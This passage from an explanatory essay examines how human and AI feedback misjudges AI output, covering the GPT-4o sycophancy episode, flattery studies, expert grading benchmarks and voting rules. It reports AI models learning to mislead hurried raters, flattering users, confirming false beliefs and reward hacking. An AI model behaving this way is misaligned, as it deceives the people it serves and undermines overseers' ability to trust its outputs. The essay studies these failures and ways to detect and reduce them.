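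They then corrected the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model or other details.

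The original team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and said they had deliberately kept the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. This reasonably describes some rating work, but the original paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model had never seen the passage.

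The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained to please a badly informed judge can also mislead people, much as Lang and colleagues' argument would suggest, but poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. The programming result is less affected. Although the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions, the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They didn't repeat the part with human raters, and Llama 3.1 is itself a 2024 model.

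*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On Marketplace, one of the three benchmarks, the model also used four kinds of misleading language much more often, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. They point out that this has already happened in a commercial product, where the feedback came from users instead of hired raters. A company can give raters instructions, check their work and dismiss the careless ones, but users who click thumbs-up have no instructions and are often rating advice about their own lives.

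In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

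A new signal can have this effect without being the largest one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the main signal has all the weight, the candid reply wins. But the flattering reply wins as soon as the thumbs signal has more than about 29% of the weight, because users' preference for flattery is stronger than the main signal's preference for candour. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

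Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite a few testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

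The trial with users was a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-up should do well in that trial whether or not its advice has improved. The testers applied a different standard, although their vague complaint doesn't prove that experts are generally better judges.

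OpenAI began the release on a Thursday. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

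This is OpenAI's own explanation, which it called an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI did not report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal. The episode is stronger evidence that a bad update can get favourable ratings than that those ratings caused all of the flattery.

### Approval of flattering replies

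If users disliked flattery, training on their approval would tend to remove it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users dislike flattery. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

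The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical.

| Compared with people who got critical replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
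|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% to 15% higher | About 9% higher |

People who got flattering replies in the real-conflict experiment also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some participants called flattering models "objective" or "honest". In an exploratory analysis of letters people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

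In the real-conflict experiment, flattery raised the quality rating by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. A small but consistent preference can still make a model more flattering, because the training algorithm compares a very large number of responses and keeps moving the model towards the ones that score higher.

The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of whether these replies served people badly, because other people had already judged who was at fault. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side. Some participants may have been right to feel wronged, and an apology might not have been the best outcome for them. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone. And they compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral reply, so people may have disliked the criticism as much as they enjoyed the praise.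 Which reaction was stronger hardly matters for training, because either one gives the flattering reply a higher reward.

Telling people that an AI system wrote a reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its influence on them. A user could therefore give flattering advice a poor rating and still follow it.

### Approval before and after regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a conversation potentially "disempowering" if it could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with the AI system's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for people, who seemed to send them unchanged.

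A study that used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 found that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases were more common in conversations about personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

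Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subjects, so the difference wasn't just due to people rating conversations about their relationships more generously.

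The ratings were different when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral judgments, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, complaining that "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average.

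Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a regrettable action because the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. But people with false beliefs usually showed no regret, because they didn't know the beliefs were false, so their approval could stay high however much harm the beliefs did. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error, except that here the person who can't see the problem is also the one it harms.

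These ratings have other weaknesses. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user who gave a high rating may still have disliked the harmful part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these data therefore can't show that the harmful replies caused the higher ratings.

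Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. The reward model was the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 360 requests that invited disempowering replies, collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the reward model select the best from increasingly large groups of these responses. If it favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among its selections as the groups grew, but their frequency changed little.

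The reward model seems better than raw thumbs ratings, since it didn't clearly favour these replies. But it did little to discourage them, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest, harmless ones. The requests were artificial and the AI system that classified the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Giving raters more information

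If the problem is what raters can't see, the obvious remedy is to show them more. The best evidence for this is Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, in which accuracy rose well above chance only when both the model and its judge had the full text. Wen and colleagues found that models trained directly on correct answers became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

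However, companies can rarely supply the correct answer for ordinary work, and showing raters everything takes time. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests. An expert grader with an hour and access to the full codebase might find those faults, but would complete far fewer comparisons than someone who spends three minutes on each. Lang and colleagues mention that companies could combine many ratings based on a partial view with a few based on a full view.

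Lang and colleagues also tested leaving raters as they are and correcting for what they couldn't see. If a company knew that raters trusted empty logs too much, it could adjust the rewards to compensate. In four simple simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, this correction found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The simulation supplied the rater's exact beliefs, which a company would have to guess. Even if the company knew those beliefs exactly, the ratings sometimes wouldn't contain enough information to work out what the rater wants.

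Providing more information is harder when people ask for personal advice. A user describing an argument with their sister gives only one side of it, and a hired rater who reads the conversation knows even less than the user.

### AI help for raters

An AI system can help a rater by splitting a long task into parts, writing tests, pointing out possible mistakes or arguing against another system's answer. For example, a rater with three minutes to check a long passage could ask a second model to find the sentence that contradicts the first model's argument. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

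*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress with one of them, debate. "Reward hacking" means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI system, rather than people, gives the feedback. The result is encouraging for companies that already use AI judges, but it doesn't establish that debate would help a hurried human rater. A persuasive argument for the wrong answer could make the rater's job harder, as it did in the reading task.

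### Written principles

A company can also write a document describing how its model should behave and use it in training, so that training depends less on what raters happen to like. According to Sharma and colleagues, companies now often create training examples from such documents, although human feedback still plays a central role.

The GPT-4o episode shows that a written principle isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. But OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy before release, and the new reward signal encouraged it. OpenAI concluded that it needed strong tests to support its stated goals, and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would be prepared to block a release because of testers' concerns, even if users' ratings were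 good. These responses are sensible, but OpenAI announced them within days of the rollback, before it could know how well they would work.

Principles have one clear advantage over approval: a rule against flattery doesn't weaken when users enjoy being flattered. But a person or AI system still has to decide whether a particular reply breaks the rule, and if that judge favors flattery as much as users do, the problem returns. People also disagree about what the rules should be, so a company has to choose how to combine their preferences.

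### Asking again later

Most users rate an answer too early to know how well it works. The developer in the invoice example clicked thumbs-up a day before anyone reviewed the fix and months before the clocks changed. If the company had asked again in April, the developer might have answered differently. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

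Waiting months for every rating would make training very slow. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a response instead, so that people see what might happen before they give feedback. A rater could see the faulty invoices that would go out in spring before choosing between the two fixes. But if the simulation left out the clock change, it wouldn't predict those invoices, and the faulty fix would look fine.

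Claude users' ratings give some support to the idea of asking later, because users who had acted on bad advice and regretted it did mark it down. But users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases ended relationships or lost money because of it, mostly went on believing it, so asking them again a month later could produce another thumbs-up. At work, the person who learns of the consequences, like the engineer on night duty in the invoice example, may not be the one who gave the rating.

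## Do experts judge AI output better than users and hired raters?

A company could ask expert graders instead of asking users again later. Careful checking catches factual mistakes that ordinary raters miss. But experts often disagree with each other, and the usual ways of collecting their judgments leave out much of what makes work useful.

### What makes one judgment better than another

One judgment can be better than another because it is closer to a known right answer. If a grader says the invoice fix will fail when the clocks change, the company can test this by setting a computer's clock to the date of the spring change. A judgment can also be better because it is more consistent, meaning that other graders, or the same grader a week later, would reach the same verdict. Or it can better predict how the work will turn out in use. A programmer from outside the company might correctly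 spot the clock error but not foresee that the team will struggle to maintain the fix.

Consistency is the easiest of these to measure, because it doesn't require a right answer. But three graders who all overlook the clock error agree perfectly, and all three are wrong. Graders can also agree by chance. If two graders each approve a random 90% of fixes without reading them, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

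κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the graders agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. For the two careless graders, both are 0.82, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Correcting for chance can make a big difference. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with two experts who decided whether a chatbot counsellor's replies were harmful. The judge matched the experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

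### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether ordinary raters notice factual errors. One group of online workers marked specific faults in AI-written text, and another rated its overall quality. The quality ratings fell most when a model refused a request, and much less when it got its facts wrong.

The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of the outputs for factual errors themselves. The workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and missed more when the text was authoritative. Ratings of a text's assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more confident.

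The workers were paying attention. In the first part of the study, they gave the lower rating to deliberately mismatched answers more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about which texts contained factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.64. Raters can therefore pay attention and agree with each other but still miss the same mistakes.

The study is weaker evidence that expertise itself helps. The "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they were testing and weren't professionals in the subjects of the texts. Their advantage may have come from checking more carefully, which an ordinary rater with enough time could also do. The models are also old, but checking a fact still takes longer than noticing a confident tone.

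### Formatting in public votes

Users of public voting sites such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) compare models on their own questions, so unlike hired raters, they know what they wanted. The sites hide the models' names from voters and use the votes to rank the models.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text tended to win, even after the researchers accounted for the model, the answer's length and several features of its language. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, and greater length by 8%.

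These effects are small for a single vote, but a model that formats heavily benefits in almost every contest. LMArena introduced a correction in 2024 that adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·d)

Here d is how much more of a feature, such as bold text, A has than B, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The full version has a separate term for each feature. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%. If two models are otherwise equally appealing but one always uses two standard deviations more bold text, it will win about 59% of their contests (1.19² ≈ 1.42, and 1.42 ÷ 2.42 ≈ 0.59). The ordinary formula would rank that model higher. In the corrected formula, the bold-text term would account for the difference, and the models would be rated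 equally.

The correction can change a ranking a lot. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, correcting for formatting made the match slightly worse on all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. *RSI Arena* (2026), where the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, also found that the correction made almost no difference to how well votes matched benchmarks. The correlation was 0.73 without it and 0.72 with it, based on only ten models.

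Voters may prefer bold text for its own sake, in which case the correction removes a bias. But better models may also organise their answers better, and then the correction penalises them for being clear. Votes alone can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that showed people the same answer with and without the bold text could. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

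Bold text raised a response's odds of winning a vote by 3% when the voter had sent more than one message, compared with 16% when the voter had sent only one. Longer use may make people care less about appearance, but those who choose to continue may also have different questions or habits.

### Professionals comparing unlabelled work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, relies on experts instead of the public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, based on work they had done. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and people, and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally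 mentioned its own name.

In the first *GDPval* results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of cases. In a 2026 update, the top model did so in about 74%.

Pairs of experts who graded the same work averaged 71% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. Two graders choosing at random without ties would average 50%, so 71% is better than chance but well short of a consensus. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

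OpenAI also asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most often they judged it acceptable but not as good, and in about 29% of ratings they rated it bad or catastrophic. A model's losses therefore include a good deal of usable work.

Experts respond to presentation too. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions, mainly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A higher win rate therefore doesn't always reflect better analysis. Experts aren't necessarily biased when they judge formatting, because a client would also object to slides with the text cut off.

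### What a finished piece of work leaves out

The GDPval graders saw a complete request and the finished work, but not the effort someone had put into gathering the background and explaining the job. When OpenAI cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5's results got worse. Most employees have to find at least some of those details themselves.

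The graders also weren't counting the cost of checking the work, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimated it separately. If an expert tries a model once and does the task by hand whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)·H

Doing a task by hand took an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times as fast as a person, and its work beat the human's on 39% of tasks. If an expert reviewed all of GPT-5's work and redid the other 61% of tasks by hand, the expected time per task would be about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, whose work beat the human's on 12.5% of tasks, the expert would take longer than without AI.

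If a more recent model's work were good enough 74% of the time and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 218 minutes, making the expert 1.8 times as fast. The formula may underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that the expert discards any inadequate work instead of fixing it. But it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that gets past the review. The times for doing the tasks by hand are professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked.

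Experts who judge a single reply have a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated written answers to mental health questions. On average, participants rated the AI answers higher than licensed therapists' answers on every quality, and even those who could tell which answers came from AI preferred them. The ratings show that the answers read well, but they don't measure whether anyone who followed them felt better a month later. The maintainers in METR's study were better placed to predict what would happen to a piece of work, because they knew the project it had to fit into.

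### Criteria written before the answer

Experts can also write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI built HealthBench this way with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. An AI model checks which criteria each reply meets, so the physicians don't have to read every new model's answers.

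For *HealthBench Professional*, a newer version of HealthBench, at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation. Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own model on it.

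The scores measure how well a reply meets the criteria, and the criteria may not cover its worst mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had another model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into each of a set of AI answers to HealthBench questions. When they scored both versions in the usual way, the most common result was a tie. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred made no noticeable difference to the score.

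Each test's result was the share of pairs in which it scored the original answer higher, counting ties as half. A perfect test would get 1 and a coin toss 0.5. HealthBench got 0.6, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. This is probably in part because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has 11. GPT-5.4's higher score therefore shows that it did more of what the physicians had asked for, but is poor evidence that it made fewer dangerous mistakes than they did.

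Twelve doctors, medical students and other clinicians reviewed a sample of the inserted errors, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They all said this about wrong doses, which were among the errors the criteria missed most often. The reviewers saw pairs of answers, so this doesn't show how many errors they would have found unprompted. But a doctor reading an answer might notice problems that nobody anticipated, which a fixed list of criteria would mostly miss.

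### When experts disagree

Doctors also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. Most of the variation was specific to the case.

Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement among physicians. They disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the medical question itself had no settled answer. Physicians can apparently agree that a reply handles an unsettled question well, but they may fill in missing facts about a patient differently.

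However, this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Differences in values are easier to see in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight five-point scales, after practising the scales together for 90 minutes. Depending on the scale, differences between the replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide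 and self-harm than about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, but only by about 0.1 points.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Agreement figures this low can arise when the replies are all much alike, because there is little real variation to detect, but that doesn't explain the disagreement on this scale.

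In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a chatbot can't know a user's circumstances, so it should explicitly remind them that it is an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought a reply was acceptable if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Neither had misread the replies. A more precise scale could have helped them agree on whether a reply contained a reminder, but it would not have resolved their disagreement about whether the reply needed one.

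Averaging their scores would give a 3, which describes neither psychiatrist's opinion. Recruiting more would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many with each view the company happened to hire. Three people are too few to show how common these views are. The paper is also unclear about harm ratings, since it describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores as more harmful.

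HealthBench's physicians may have shown fewer personal differences because they were answering yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, after someone had already decided what a good reply should contain. The disagreement about values may have come up earlier, when the physicians were choosing the criteria, and so not appeared in the verdicts.

### AI models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so companies often train or instruct an AI model to grade as experts would. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. The grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when grading the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own responses, and they still recommend human graders. On HealthBench, the AI grader agreed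 with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

Agreement with experts can't establish that these AI judges are nearly as good as experts. Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a perfect AI judge would agree with each of them 80% of the time. But an AI judge that had learned to copy one expert, including the mistakes, could agree with that expert 95% of the time while being right only about as often as the expert. To tell the two AI judges apart, a company would need some cases where it knew the right answer.

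An AI judge's standards also depend on the people it is checked against, who may not be experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write the criteria, but the AI judges were compared with people who weren't experts in the field. Even a judge that agreed with them perfectly would be applying the criteria as non-experts do.

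In *RSI Arena*, the two benchmarks that correlated most closely with the public's ratings (0.95 and 0.85) both use AI judges to assess everyday chat. These judges seem to be very good at predicting what voters like, which may include long answers.

AI judges can catch errors that the experts' criteria miss if they have another source to check answers against. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with an inserted error, that HealthBench's criteria had scored equally. They had an AI system look up each medical claim online, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked whether those claims were true, so some of the flags may have been false alarms and others may have been real mistakes.

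## Whose judgment should be used for which decision?

Experts catch some errors that users miss, but they can't see everything users know about their own work. Timing a task shows only how long it took. No single group can therefore settle every decision about an AI system, but a firm or an AI company can apply the same five tests to anyone whose judgment it might use.

### Five tests for a judge

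A good judge sees the evidence that matters to the decision and can compare the work with what would have happened without the AI system. It helps if the judge also bears the consequences, because people who have to live with bad work have a reason to look for its faults. The judge should have little to gain from giving a particular answer, and someone should have checked the judge's earlier answers against what happened. A good record can make up for failing the other tests. For example, people can trust a weather forecaster who doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong forecast if the earlier forecasts matched how often it rained.

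| Judge | Sees the relevant evidence | Can compare with the counterfactual | Bears the consequences | Has little to gain from one answer | Record against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline users | How the work was done and how tiring it was, but not later costs | Poorly, except on short, familiar tasks | Of their own lost time, but often not of later faults | No: careers, job fears and enjoyment all matter | A few trials, where they were mostly too optimistic |
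| Recipients | The finished work and the time it costs them | Partly: they know colleagues' earlier work, but may have to guess which work involved AI | Yes | Mostly, though some dislike AI | Very little |
| Managers | Results and spending across a team, but little of the checking | Partly, by comparing teams or periods | Of missed targets and wasted money | Not if they argued for buying the tool | None for AI's effect on their own teams |
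| Expert graders | Faults in the finished work, but not always how it will fit in | Yes, if they compare it with unlabelled human work | Rarely | Usually, unless AI threatens their own jobs | Some, though companies more often check whether experts agree |
| Hired raters | What they can notice in a few minutes | Only with another AI system's answer | No | It depends how the company pays them | Poor on some questions with known answers |
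| Measured records | Only what someone chose to record | Yes, in a randomised trial | Not applicable | Not applicable, but whoever chose the measure may want a good result | Good for time, poor for lines of code |

Two of the tests, bearing the consequences of the decision and having nothing to gain from a good score, often conflict. A developer who would lose a favourite tool if it scored badly passes the first and therefore fails the second. Recipients do fairly well on most of the tests, but few studies have asked for their views.

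### The case for each kind of judge

A firm can reasonably let users choose which tasks to give an AI agent, but it shouldn't use their uncorrected estimates to work out what the agent is worth. Only frontline users know how much guidance a system needed and which tasks they kept out of a trial. They also have some idea of where AI helps, but the developers in METR's early-2025 trial were badly wrong about how much it helped.

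Experts are the obvious choice when mistakes are dangerous and hard to see. If hurried raters all overlook a wrong dose, hiring more like them won't help. But experts often disagree, and some of their disagreements are about values. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses giving more weight to experienced evaluators, which would break the democratic rule that every vote counts equally. The extra weight makes sense when the question is whether a dose is safe, because some people are more likely to be right. It is harder to justify when the question is how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, since the answer depends partly on what that person wants.

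With measured outcomes, nobody has to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. In METR's trial, only the measurements showed that AI was slowing developers down. But people tend to measure what is easy to count. In the studies Wittig and colleagues reviewed, time was the most common kind of measure, and no study counted stress or fatigue as part of productivity. They warn that a tool can look good on output measures while creating extra correction and maintenance work.

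The other option is to combine the judgments of everyone the system affects. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a varied group is less likely to overlook something important, and that more people will accept a system if they had a say in it. In the invoice example, the developer, the reviewer and the engineer on night duty each know something the other two don't.

Someone has to choose how to combine the answers, and this choice can determine the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

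| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner here. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. If the group instead eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, C drops out and A beats B by 12 to 11. In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both others. A rule that ignores the narrowest of these majorities (A over B) picks B.

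### Should managers answer first?

In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported large gains from AI. METR then advised AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers, rather than employees, how much value employees gain from it. METR reasons that managers and researchers are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI pays off, so their answers might be more grounded and less biased. This is among METR's highest-confidence recommendations, but it presents no evidence that managers' estimates are more accurate.

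The advice to rely on managers' judgment is more persuasive for value than for time. A manager may know that nobody needed the dashboard an analyst built in an hour, and can compare the work of several people, including some who hardly use AI. A manager also doesn't get the feeling of speed that comes from handing work to an agent.

Managers often don't see the time their staff spend checking AI output, so they can't subtract it from the time AI saves. Staff may also exaggerate or hide how much AI helps them.

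An engineering manager at an AI company who reviews the team's code will notice far more about an AI system's effects than an executive who sees only a dashboard. Productivity researchers may do better than either if they can link the time the system saves a code's author to the extra time a reviewer spends. But consulting them adds little if their figures come from a staff survey.

A firm could follow METR's advice for the part of the question managers can answer. It would ask users how long they spent doing and checking the work, and ask recipients how long they spent on what they received. It would then show managers both figures and ask them what the resulting work was worth.

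### Correcting self-reports with a timed group

A firm can survey all its staff cheaply, but timing them all would be expensive. As a compromise, it can time a small random group and use the results to estimate how wrong the survey answers are.

Suppose staff report that an AI tool saves them 28% of their time on average. The people in the timed group report 30%, but the firm measures a saving of only 12%. They have overestimated by 18 percentage points, so the firm subtracts 18 from everyone's average:

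28 + (12 − 30) = 10

The corrected estimate is 10%, slightly lower than the measured 12%, because the timed group reported slightly more benefit than staff in general. This suggests that its members happen to benefit a little more than average.

This is a simple case of a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed it for combining many predictions from a machine-learning model with a few careful measurements, but self-reports can take the place of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, which for this example would be

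estimate = λ × 28 + (12 − λ × 30)

where λ is how much the firm relies on the self-reports. If λ is 1, the estimate is 10%. If it is 0, the firm ignores the self-reports and uses the measured 12%, and if it is a half, the estimate is 11%. None of these choices biases the result, provided the firm fixes λ in advance, but some give a more precise estimate than others.

Self-reports can be much too high and still be useful, as long as people who save more time also report saving more. If reports and measured savings vary by similar amounts from person to person, then with λ (the weight given to the reports) set to 1, the reports improve the estimate only if their correlation with the measurements is above about 0.5. A firm could also choose λ from its data, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can do worse than using the measurements alone unless the correlation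 is high enough. How high depends on how many people the firm measured. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many measurements a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as measurements will choose too small a sample.

The correction assumes that the timed group misjudges its savings by the same amount, on average, as everyone else. This is reasonable if the group was chosen at random, but not if its members volunteered. If keen volunteers overestimate by 18 points and their colleagues by only 5, the correction could put the colleagues' saving at 10% when it is really about 23%. For the same reason, a firm can't subtract the 39-point error in METR's trial from its own survey results. The trial covered 16 open-source developers using early-2025 tools, and nothing suggests that they misjudged AI by the same amount as an accounts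 department does today.

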